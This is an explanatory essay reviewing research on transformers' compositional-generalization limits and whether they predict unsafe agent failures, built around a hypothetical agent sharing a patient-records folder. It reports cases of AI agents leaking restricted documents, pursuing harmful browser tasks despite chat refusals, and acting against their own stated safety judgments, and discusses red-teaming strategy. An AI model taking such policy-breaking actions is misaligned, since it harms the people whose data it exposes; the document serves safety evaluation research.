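# Can the limits of compositional generalization predict how AI agents will fail?

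## What would it mean to predict an agent's failures from the limits of its architecture?

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a fixed stack of layers, and predicts the next token. A model can reason inside those layers without writing any steps, which researchers call latent reasoning. It can also write intermediate steps into the text and read them back, which they call a chain of thought. The number of layers doesn't increase when a question gets harder, so latent reasoning is limited to a fixed amount of computation per token.

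An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps. At each step, the model takes in the history so far and produces either a tool call, such as one that shares a file, or a text reply (Wu and Gong, 2026, *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*). Before release, developers check agents for unsafe behavior in prepared situations (safety evaluations) and search for inputs or situations that make them behave badly (red-teaming). Neither method can cover every situation. A company with 100 folders, 20 rules about data and 10 tools needs 130 tests to check each item alone, but 20,000 to check every combination of a folder, a rule and a tool.

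Researchers have documented two weaknesses of transformers that might help testers decide where to look among the 20,000. Transformers often fail to combine things they know separately, and they often fail on problems longer than those in their training. A forecast about agents based on either weakness depends on four claims. The weakness has to exist in trained transformers. It has to persist in current models, which are far larger and can write out their reasoning. It has to produce unsafe actions, not just wrong answers. And ordinary evaluations have to miss those actions. Most of the evidence bears on one of these claims at a time.

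### From systematicity to SCAN

Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of parts that were each learned separately. For example, a model whose training included "black dog" and "white cat" should also handle "black cat" (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Concept Search*).

The worry that neural networks lack this ability is older than the transformer. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued against the idea that the mind, at the level of thought, is a network of simple connected units. Their evidence was that certain abilities come together, which they called systematicity. Anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas someone who had only memorized a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that thoughts, like sentences,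 have reusable parts that keep their meaning from one thought to the next. They applied the same reasoning to inference. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing both times. Nothing in the networks they had in mind forces related abilities to come together, so such a network could have what they called a "punctate" mind, a collection of unconnected abilities.

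One can accept the observation and still doubt that it settles anything about the brain. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves allowed that a network might implement a system of symbols. Whether a given trained network is punctate remains an empirical question. It matters to a tester because, if the network is punctate, passing on "John loves the girl" is no evidence about "the girl loves John".

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) measured compositional generalization with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in a toy language of 13 words. A network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk". When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best network translated 99.8% of the test commands correctly. When they trained on commands that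 need at most 22 actions and tested on those that need 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. Giving that network the correct length in advance raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point explained only part of the failure. In the hardest version, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The best score on commands that combined "jump" with other words was 1.2%.

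These were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, so their scores are not evidence about current models. *Jump to Better Conclusions* (2018) also argued that the test itself, SCAN, does not necessarily measure strong generalization.

 

The SCAN results complicate any forecast from architecture alone, because the same network design can fail or succeed at a combination depending on its training data. When Lake and Baroni ran the same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump", the best network scored 90.3%. The action of turning left also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the network had been trained on it in other contexts. Adding 32 combined "jump" commands to the training set raised the score on the rest to 88.4%.

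Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found something similar in transformers. They trained small models to apply sequences of text operations, then tested them on new sequences. Some of the new sequences were equivalent to ones in the training data. For example, sorting the letters of a word and then picking the most frequent one gives the same result as doing those steps in reverse order. Models that gave only the final answer did well when the test contained many such equivalents, but fell to near zero when every test sequence did something that no training sequence did. Most of these models had three layers, so the result is evidence that the weakness exists, but little evidence about whether it persists at scale. It does give testers a reason to doubt a pass on an apparently new combination, which may be equivalent to one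 the model saw in training.

### The Atlas folder

Suppose a company's agent knows that the folder Atlas holds patient records and that patient records may not leave the company. Here, "knows" means that it answers correctly when asked about either fact. Each is an atomic fact, meaning a single stored fact. An employee then asks the agent to share Atlas with a contractor at another firm.

The agent answers correctly when a tester asks what Atlas holds or whether patient records may leave the company. But the request to share the Atlas folder with a contractor doesn't mention patient records, so the agent has to retrieve what Atlas holds, use that to retrieve the rule, and follow the rule by not making the tool call. Neither test checks whether it does this. "May Atlas leave the company?" is a two-hop question, meaning that the answer requires chaining two atomic facts. "Patient records" is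 the bridge entity, the unstated item that links them. An agent that never makes this link will share the folder even if it passes both tests.

Agents do show roughly this kind of gap. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) built three tests from each of 328 recorded runs in which agents had done something risky with simulated tools. Models were right more than 98% of the time when asked whether an abstract description of the action was risky. They recognized the risk in 78.2% of cases on average when shown the run itself, but acted safely in only 4.8 to 25.6% of cases, depending on the model, when placed in the run just before the risky step. The runs were selected because they had gone wrong, so the last range doesn't show how often agents act safely in ordinary work. The models were also mostly from 2024, though they included the reasoning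 model DeepSeek-R1. And the abstract descriptions combined some of the relevant facts in advance. For example, "the agent deleted the files without verifying their importance" already indicates the danger.

Observing the gap does not establish its cause, either. *Privacy in Action* (2025) notes that models often recognize information as private and leak it anyway, which could happen with or without a failure to combine facts. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-weight models that judged an action forbidden and still preferred it. Information about the action's safety could still be read from the models' internal states when they chose. But an intervention that pushed the stated judgment toward "block" shifted the choice of action only 1.0 to 3.6% as much as an intervention aimed directly at the action. In such cases the model has already reached the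 right conclusion, but that conclusion has little effect on its action.

Wu and Gong describe a case that looks even more like Atlas. A user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, and the folder contains a staffing document restricted to HR and management. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such risky cases. But nothing visible to the agent marked the document as restricted, so being better at combining facts would not have helped. A forecast based on the limits of composition should get credit only for failures in which the agent had both facts and didn't connect them.

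### Three hypotheses

The chaining hypothesis is that agents will miss harms that they could recognize only by linking facts, as in the Atlas example. Experiments on small transformers suggest a mechanism for this failure. They study grokking, in which a model generalizes only after training has continued far beyond a perfect fit to the data. The obvious way to avoid the failure is a chain of thought. An agent that writes "Atlas holds patient records" before it acts has the bridge entity, patient records, in its context and only has to apply the rule. So the hypothesis should hold best when agents act without writing such steps.

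According to the length hypothesis, agents will lose safe behavior as tasks get longer. The agent would refuse to share Atlas if that were the first request, but share it if the same request came as the fortieth step of an office move. SCAN networks similarly fail on long commands, but they fail by producing the wrong sequence, whereas an agent could complete the office move correctly and still break the rule along the way.

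The transfer hypothesis is that agents will not apply safety rules to unfamiliar combinations of task and tool. An agent might refuse to email Atlas to the contractor but copy it to a drive the contractor can open, because the task was a backup. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a browser agent built on GPT-4o that pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviors, although it refused the same requests in chat. However, people had rewritten the prompts for the browser version, so the tool was not the only difference.

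### How much a prediction can claim

A prediction about Atlas could be made at three strengths. The weakest is that agents will sometimes make one class of error, sharing a folder when the rule against sharing it depends on the folder's contents rather than its name. This gives a red team somewhere to start, but it is hard to refute because a single instance confirms it.

A stronger prediction ranks situations by risk, for example by rating the Atlas request as riskier than the same request for a folder called "Patient records". Researchers usually score a ranking by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Lu and colleagues try to produce such a ranking from a model's internals, without testing the combinations.

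The strongest kind of prediction gives a failure rate, such as "12% of these requests will end with the folder shared". The predicted rates have to be calibrated, meaning that about 12% of the cases given a 12% risk should fail.

A forecaster can predict a model's overall success rate without being able to tell which questions it is more likely to get right. Suppose a model answers 71% of a benchmark correctly and a forecaster gives every question a 71% chance of success. The average is exactly right, but the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because every question has the same score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about average accuracy, the usual summary of a benchmark. The paper's own predictor rates how much knowledge, reasoning and other abilities each question demands. Across 15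 models, the newest from the generation of OpenAI's o1, it reached an average AUROC of 0.84 on familiar benchmarks and 0.75 on benchmarks withheld from its training. These results are for questions with right answers and don't cover agents that use tools.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure never seen before. The method treats kinds of failure the way an ecologist treats species. The more often new runs turn up new kinds, the more kinds remain unseen. Testers can check the bound as often as they like and stop when it is low enough. The guarantee requires test tasks that resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way. Testers could not use the bound to predict that the next failure will involve a folder like Atlas. A forecast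 from architecture describes the failure but gives no rate, so the two could be useful together.

### Beating the simple guess

Agents fail more often on harder inputs. Predicting failure from difficulty alone requires no knowledge of a model's architecture, yet it is surprisingly hard to beat. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose every run of the easy task is given a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the hard task a risk of 0.9. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed run and a successful one, these scores order 81 correctly and one wrongly. The other 18 are ties, each counted as half, so the AUROC is 0.90. Within either task, the AUROC is only 0.5, because every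 run has the same score and the scores cannot distinguish failures from successes.

The same thing happens at scale. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. A score based only on how often other models failed each issue predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors based on the agent's own run as it unfolded reached about 0.62, and added nothing measurable once the issue's difficulty and the model were known. Failing to fix software is not the same as acting unsafely, but the statistical problem is the same for any kind of failure.

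Each hypothesis therefore needs its own comparison. For chaining, suppose an agent recalls each of the two Atlas facts 95% of the time, independently. It will recall both only about 90% of the time, so forgetting alone would explain a 10% failure rate, without any special difficulty in combining the facts. For length, suppose every step has a 1% chance of an unsafe action. A 10-step task then goes wrong about 10% of the time and a 100-step task about 63% of the time, even though the agent has not become less safe during the task. The length hypothesis requires the risk per step to rise. For transfer, an unfamiliar combination of task and tool should be compared with a familiar one that is equally hard, because an agent that breaks the rule equally often in both is struggling with difficulty rather than novelty.

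## Why do transformers fail to combine facts they have learned?

The most detailed answer comes from small transformers that researchers trained from scratch on invented facts. When a commercial model answers a two-hop question correctly, it may have combined two facts, or its training text may have contained the answer. With invented facts, the researchers know which facts, and which combinations of them, were in the training data. The results are good evidence that trained transformers have this weakness, but weaker evidence about the far larger models that run agents.

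### An experiment with invented facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, and each of those leads to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. The model had to learn a rule for chaining them:

(h, r1, b) and (b, r2, t) imply (h, r1, r2, t)

Here h is the entity the question starts from, b is the bridge entity, t is the answer, and r1 and r2 are relations. For example, Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, so Barack's wife was born in 1964. The model receives "Barack, wife, born in" and has to produce "1964" as the next token. It cannot write "Michelle" first, so it has to do any chaining internally, through latent reasoning. The first hop is from Barack to Michelle, and the second is from Michelle to 1964.

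The researchers randomly split the atomic facts into 38,000 in-distribution facts and 2,000 out-of-distribution facts. The model trained on all 40,000 individually, and on two-hop facts built only from the in-distribution set. It therefore learned the out-of-distribution facts but never saw them as part of a chain. The researchers used new combinations of in-distribution facts to test whether the model had learned the rule, and combinations of out-of-distribution facts to test whether it could apply the rule to anything it knew.

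The main model had eight layers and the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its training data contained 7.2 two-hop facts for every in-distribution atomic fact. After about 14,000 training steps, it got more than 99% of its training examples right, but its accuracy on new in-distribution combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, accuracy on those new combinations was close to 100%, an example of grokking. Accuracy on combinations of isolated facts stayed at zero through 2 million steps.

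More data of the same kind didn't help. When Wang and colleagues added entities but kept the ratio of two-hop to atomic facts constant, the delay before generalization stayed about the same relative to the time needed to fit the training data. Larger models needed fewer steps but ended with the same results. Raising the ratio shortened the delay. With 18 two-hop facts per atomic fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new in-distribution combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. But accuracy on isolated facts was zero at every ratio.

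### The two-hop circuit

To find out why, the researchers looked at the model's hidden states. A hidden state is a long list of numbers, and a transformer computes one for each input token at each layer. The logit lens is a way to read a hidden state from the middle of the network by applying the step that normally turns the last layer's state into scores for the next token. If "Michelle" gets the highest score, the state carries information about Michelle.

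That doesn't show the model uses the information, so Wang and colleagues also used causal tracing. They ran the model on a normal input, such as "Barack, wife, born in", and on the same input with one token replaced, such as "Barack, mother, born in", which has a different answer. Then they repeated the normal run with one hidden state copied in from the altered run. If the answer changed, that state had influenced it. They measured the strength of the influence by the share of examples in which the answer changed.

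Together, the two methods revealed a circuit that divides at layer 5. The lower layers combine "Barack" and "wife" to retrieve Michelle and store her representation at the position of the token "wife". They also pass "born in" upward mostly unprocessed. The upper layers combine Michelle with "born in", look up the year, and output 1964.

The model therefore has to store the fact "Michelle was born in 1964" twice, in the lower layers to answer a direct question about Michelle and in the upper layers to answer the question about Barack's wife. Each layer in a standard transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot use the copy stored in the lower ones.

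The circuit's first lookup formed before its second. When grokking began, the bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 but had very little influence on the answer. That influence then grew steadily. So for much of training, the model retrieved Michelle as Barack's wife but still answered from memory.

### Why the model stops memorizing, and what it leaves out

Wang and colleagues explain why a model that already fits its training data would still change how it does so by counting the facts that each solution has to store. A model that memorizes everything needs the 40,000 atomic facts plus 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 two-hop facts, or 313,600 in total. The circuit needs 40,000 facts in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of each fact that served as a second hop, which makes at most 80,000, about a quarter as many. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks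 the weights and, in the long run, favors the solution that stores fewer facts.

The count also explains why the ratio matters. With 18 two-hop facts per atomic fact, memorizing would require storing 724,000 facts, while the circuit would still need no more than 80,000. Counting facts is a crude way to compare the two, since it ignores the rest of the machinery and treats every fact as equally hard to store. But it led to the correct prediction that stronger weight decay would make grokking happen sooner.

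The circuit needs at most 78,000 stored facts to fit the training data, rather than 80,000, because the 2,000 isolated facts never served as a second hop in training. That difference explains the failure. Storing a second copy of the isolated facts would have required more storage without improving any training answer. When Wang and colleagues tested the model on questions about isolated facts, the hidden states at layer 5 contained the correct bridge entity and relation, just as they did for in-distribution questions, so the second lookup lacked only the fact itself.

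If this is right, the same failure should not appear in a task that needs two facts but not in sequence. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and training a model to compare two entities on an attribute. They again kept 10% of the atomic facts isolated, and the model again generalized only through grokking, but this time it also succeeded on the isolated facts. Its lower layers retrieved both values in parallel, and its upper layers compared them. The upper layers had to store the order of ages, but not each entity's age.

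Latent reasoning can work well when the circuit suits the problem, as a harder version of the comparison task shows. In this version, some entities' ages were withheld, so the model had to infer them from comparisons with other entities. The small grokked transformer got 99.3% right. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in 2024, had the facts in their prompts and scored between 11.3% and 37.3%, where guessing would give 33.3%. Transformers can therefore combine learned facts in some tasks. The failure concerns chains, in which the result of one lookup is the input to the next.

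### It is the second fact that has to be familiar

The original test of isolated facts used them for both hops, so it could not show which hop caused the failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment with the same numbers of facts and tested the hops separately. When only the first hop was isolated, the model eventually learned to generalize, though later than on fully in-distribution questions. When the second hop was isolated, the model kept failing no matter how long it trained. The storage argument predicts this asymmetry, because the lower layers hold all 40,000 facts and the upper layers do not.

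Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found that practice using a fact as the first hop of a question didn't teach the model to use it as the second. They selected certain facts and removed every training question that used them as the second hop, but kept the questions that used them as the first. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second hop, while its performance on other questions did not change. The model also learned to use a fact as the second hop sooner when the fact appeared in that position more often in training.

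The same experiments suggest that finding the bridge entity in a model's hidden states is a poor way to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Early in training, Ye and colleagues could already read the bridge entity from layer 5 in 92.1% of in-distribution cases, but the model could answer hardly any new two-hop questions. A better sign was whether the model represented the same entity similarly when it reached it by different routes, for example Michelle as Barack's wife and as Sasha's mother.

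Zhang and colleagues explain the upper layers' problem a little differently. When the model trains on a single fact, the lower layers have already retrieved the answer, so training teaches the upper layers only to translate it into an output token, not to look anything up. As evidence, they found that a simple linear formula could predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

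They then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, feeding in hidden states instead of tokens, without any two-hop questions. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions that had been failing. This result fits both descriptions, since the extra training gives the upper layers both the missing facts and practice retrieving them. It is also some of the best evidence for the mechanism, because the training directly repairs the proposed fault.

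### Letting the layers share what they know

If transformers fail because they keep facts in two separate stores, a network with only one store should do better. Wang and colleagues built such a network by making the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four. The input in effect passes through the same layers twice, so both lookups use the same store. This network did learn to combine isolated facts, although it took much longer than with the other facts.

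Later studies of such looped transformers agree that looping helps models combine facts, but differ on how much. The looped model of Zhang and colleagues scored 97% when the second hop was isolated and 84% when both were. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, it scored 79% and 66%. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that repeating a block of four layers is enough for a model to combine isolated facts. *DiscoLoop* (2026) finds that looping enables two-hop generalization, but that accuracy stays far from perfect, especially on out-of-distribution questions.

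The storage argument does not fully explain a result in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Looped models that had already learned to combine facts were trained further on 2,000 new facts, mixed with old facts and old two-hop questions. Models with a working circuit could immediately use a new fact as a first hop. When they needed it as a second hop, they found the bridge entity but then failed, even though a looped model has no second store from which the fact could be missing. Sharing weights makes it possible for a model to use all its facts in either position, but evidently doesn't guarantee it.

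He and colleagues also found that grokking and the circuit can each occur without the other. In their ordinary training runs, accuracy on isolated facts stabilized only after about a million steps. When they added training questions that used each isolated fact in both positions, the circuit formed within 300,000 steps. When they added only questions that used the isolated facts second, accuracy on the test questions still rose late, as in grokking, but the model reached correct answers without a readable bridge entity in its middle layers. The researchers call such models "fake grokked".

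Fake grokked models did about as well as the others on the original isolated facts, but after further training they could not combine new facts with old ones. A model's test score may therefore not show whether it can use facts it learns later. This evidence comes only from looped models, and the researchers identified the circuit by checking whether the bridge entity was readable, which doesn't prove that the model uses it.

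### What the training data can and cannot fix

The zero score on isolated facts also depends on what else is in the training data. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models on single facts without any two-hop questions, but added trivial examples in which the model has to repeat a bridge entity, such as "Michelle → Michelle". With these examples, which they call the identity bridge, standard transformers could answer two-hop questions about facts that had appeared only in isolation.

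The models don't seem to answer by chaining facts, however. Lin and colleagues got the same effect in a model too simple to perform two steps. Each input token has a fixed list of scores, one for every possible output. The model adds up the lists for the tokens in the question and picks the output with the highest total. For "Barack, wife, born in", it never works out that the wife is Michelle. The relation words mainly determine the type of answer, so the model gets the right year, 1964, only if Barack's own list happens to favor it.

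The identity bridge makes that happen. Training on "Barack, wife → Michelle" gives Barack's list a high score for Michelle. Training on "Michelle → Michelle" and "Michelle, born in → 1964" gives Michelle's list high scores for both Michelle and 1964. Lin and colleagues prove that, in the simplest version of the task, training favors compact solutions in which lists that share one pattern tend to share the rest. Barack's list therefore also gets a high score for 1964. Without the identity examples, training doesn't connect Michelle as an answer to Michelle as the start of a new question.

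The result is a direct association between Barack and 1964, which gets less reliable as the number of possible chains grows. Accuracy was close to perfect when the data had one kind of first hop and fell steadily as the researchers increased the number to nine. The simple model explains why. If Barack's list favors both his wife's year of birth and his mother's, adding a fixed list for "wife" cannot reliably pick out the right one. Small models built like LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma, three families of open-weight language models, showed the same decline.

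This matters for larger models because ordinary text often trains them to repeat names, which Lin and colleagues regard as a latent form of the identity bridge. A large model may therefore succeed on some combinations that the original eight-layer model always failed, but by a method that fails when an entity is part of many chains.

Transformers need much more training data to learn to combine longer chains of facts. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models on a world of 500 entities and 20 relations. For questions that combine two facts (two hops), 20,000 training questions were enough. Three hops took 10 times as many, and four hops 100 times as many. With 50 times as many, accuracy on four hops was still only 6.3%.

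The cause was the number of possible sequences of relations, which grows by a factor of 20 with each hop. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the original 20,000 questions were enough for four-hop chains. Teaching the model short chains before long ones also cut the number of questions needed for four hops, from 100 times the original amount to five times.

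Yao and colleagues found that their models looked up one entity after another in successively deeper layers, and they proved a lower bound on the number of layers, L, needed for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits of numerical precision, d is the width of the hidden state and H is the number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The proof assumes that the model attends to the same positions whichever entity the question is about. The bound is also very loose. With 16 bits, a width of 768 and 12 heads, it requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. Measurements of how much training data models need are a better guide to where they will struggle.

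The same divide between comparing and chaining appears with real-world facts. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of Wikipedia-based questions with only about one two-hop fact for every two atomic facts, too few for grokking. They used a language model to generate more, some of them false, until there were 8 two-hop facts per atomic fact for comparison questions and 6.25 for chained ones.

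A small GPT-2 model trained on the enlarged data scored 96% on out-of-distribution comparisons, the task to which the paper's headline figure of 95 to 100% applies. On chained questions, it scored 93% in-distribution and 7% out-of-distribution. The added data taught the model to combine facts in new ways if it had already seen them in chains, but barely helped with facts it had not.

### Signs of the same circuit in pretrained models

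All these models learned from data that the researchers designed. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same process in six ordinary pretrained language models, from Pythia 6.9B to LLaMA 3 70B. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded questions that a model could answer with part of the wording missing, since those might not require chaining facts.

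They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and lets the model describe what it represents. John Lennon typically became readable in the early layers, at the end of the words "the performer of Imagine". Yoko Ono appeared later, at the end of the question. The circuit in the small models works in the same order.

It also suggests that a model can fail by identifying Lennon too late, when the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong even though it had learned both facts, copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the model continue. This gives the model another pass through layers that may hold the missing fact, much as a looped transformer does. It corrected 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and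 the position in the question.

Those percentages are upper limits because the researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs to try. The evidence on timing is mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge entity became readable later, on average, in failed questions than in successful ones, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it became readable slightly earlier. The experiment is good evidence that some failures come from a second lookup in the wrong layers, but it doesn't show that most do.

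Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models follow this order on longer chains. They studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. In four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at about layer 4 on average, and the first bridge entity became readable between layers 5 and 6. A strict sequence of lookups could not produce the answer before the bridge entity.

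Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including some from far along the chain, and that later layers select among them. On this view, a model can recall each fact when asked directly and still fail on the longer question, because its wording doesn't activate the right fact strongly enough. Familiarity might then be more a matter of degree than a yes-or-no condition.

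Two-hop questions showed no inversion, so the finding is not evidence against the two-hop circuit. For longer chains, it is less safe to assume that a model fails at a particular hop because a certain layer lacks a certain fact. Both studies used models released by 2024, and neither examined agents.

### What this predicts for an agent

The circuit also explains why writing out the intermediate step should help. Once the model writes "Michelle", the name is fed back in as an ordinary input token, so the lower layers can look up her year of birth.

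Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, found that small transformers can combine knowledge they learned separately if the prompt includes a worked example. They trained the models on fragments of longer chains and tested them on whole chains with the steps written out. The models almost always failed without an example but improved sharply with one, even though no complete chain had appeared in training.

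The models' mistakes show that they needed the example to choose which item should come next. Given the correct steps so far and the name of the next item, they could work out its value without any example. Writing steps down therefore helps a model retrieve a fact, but the model still has to choose the right fact to retrieve. If an agent writes a long plan that never mentions what is in a folder, the plan won't help it take those contents into account.

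If an agent acts without writing out the relevant step, the mechanism predicts that it will fail on facts it never used as the second step of a chain during training. In the Atlas example, the second step is the rule that patient records may not leave the company. If training included many cases in which the agent had to get from a folder to its contents and then to this rule, a new folder should cause little trouble, provided the agent has learned what the folder holds. But if training only ever stated the rule, the agent may share the folder even though it can recite the rule.

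A tester using this account would therefore vary the rules before varying the folders, starting with policies developers had recently added as bare statements. The prediction covers only rules the model has to retrieve from its weights. The experiments on stored facts do not show what happens when the rule is in the agent's instructions or the folder's contents are already on the screen.

Testers could check the prediction by comparing two sets of rules that an agent recalls equally well when asked, one that its training only stated and one that its training also applied. If the agent broke both equally often when acting without written reasoning, the two-hop circuit would be a poor guide to its failures.

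## How well do current models combine facts without writing out their reasoning?

To test whether deployed models share the weakness of small transformers, researchers have had to rule out ways of answering a two-hop question without chaining two facts. Nearly all of the evidence comes from questions and puzzles rather than from agents performing tasks.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure of the weakness called the compositionality gap. It is the share of multi-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only questions whose parts it can answer separately. This restriction separates a failure to combine facts from a lack of the facts themselves.

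Models can answer some of these questions through shortcuts, without combining the facts, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could give that answer without retrieving the year if it had often seen Johansson's name near "United States", or if it guessed the United States whenever a question asked for a country. Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts. They also found shortcuts in the questions of Press and colleagues, who had tried to write questions unlikely to appear in training text.

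Yang and colleagues built their own dataset, SOCRATES, from pairs of facts that are each well known but that few texts would mention together. They searched 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document. These documents stood in for the models' training data, which most companies don't publish, but the strongest results held up when the researchers repeated the check with Google Search. They also removed questions in which a name gives the answer away, as "University of Washington" does for its country. When they tested a model, they excluded questions that it could guess without the starting entity, and answers in which it wrote out the bridge entity first.

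Researchers tested 41 models when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best available. Each question required combining two facts through a shared "bridge" entity. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, the best models answered more than 80% of the questions whose separate facts they knew. When the bridge was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born, they answered about 5%. Larger models were only slightly better. With a chain of thought, the same models did much better, and about equally well for every kind of bridge.

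An average over all the questions would have hidden this difference. SOCRATES has 7,232 questions, of which 6,975 go through a year and only 166 through a country. A model that had learned all the facts and scored 80% on countries and 5% on years would average about 7% across the two groups. The 80% is also less certain than the 5% because it is based on far fewer questions.

It is unclear why years are so much harder. One possible explanation is that large models, like the small transformers, have had too little practice with the second hop. Ordinary text often moves from a place to its country and then to a fact about that country, but seldom from a person's year of birth to that year's Nobel laureate. However, Yang and colleagues found the bridge entity in the models' hidden states more often for the kinds of question that models answered well. With years, large models may therefore often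 fail earlier than the small transformers did, by not retrieving the bridge entity at all. A tester who assumed that only unfamiliar rules cause failures would miss this kind.

### Invented facts in large models

To rule out shortcuts, researchers have also fine-tuned large models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented (synthetic) facts. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. The models failed to combine two synthetic facts, but could combine a synthetic fact with a natural one they had learned in their original training.

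The success is unusually clear evidence that large language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, because they could not have got the answer from memory or a shortcut. The failure is more ambiguous, since a fact learned through brief, artificial fine-tuning may be harder to use than one the model met in thousands of documents. The researchers warn that an artificial set-up can produce spurious failures, just as shortcuts can produce spurious successes.

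The storage argument from the small transformers would explain both results if the natural fact came second, because a model has had many chances to use a natural fact as a second hop and none to use a newly taught one. In the Atlas example, where the agent learned its rules would then matter. If a company fine-tunes its agent on a list of folders and a list of house policies, both facts are new, which is the combination that failed. If the rule is instead a general one about medical confidentiality that appeared throughout the model's training, the agent has a better chance of connecting it to a new folder.

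### Longer chains of natural facts

A later test used natural facts again, but chained them in ways that hardly anyone would write down. One question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The bridge entity is 86 and the answer is radon. Other questions use a number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or an award winner by year. The questions are worded so that the answers vary widely, and always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The test also avoids phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may recognize as a name for Andrew Johnson without doing a lookup.

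GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from 2025, got 31% and 7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60% and 34%. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. The links in these chains are mostly numbers, which resemble the years in SOCRATES more than the countries. The 60% therefore looks like a large advance on 5%, though the two datasets differ too much for an exact comparison.

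Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the test started the model's answer for it and counted as wrong any response that came back with reasoning. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it, in which case its scores are too high. Newer models were not always better. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

The prompt also had a large effect on scores. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers give no information about the question, but each extra token gives the model more computation. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 46% on two-hop questions and from 34% to 18% on three-hop questions. Restricting the two-hop questions to better-known facts raised Opus 4 from 31% to 52% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro from 60% to 53%.

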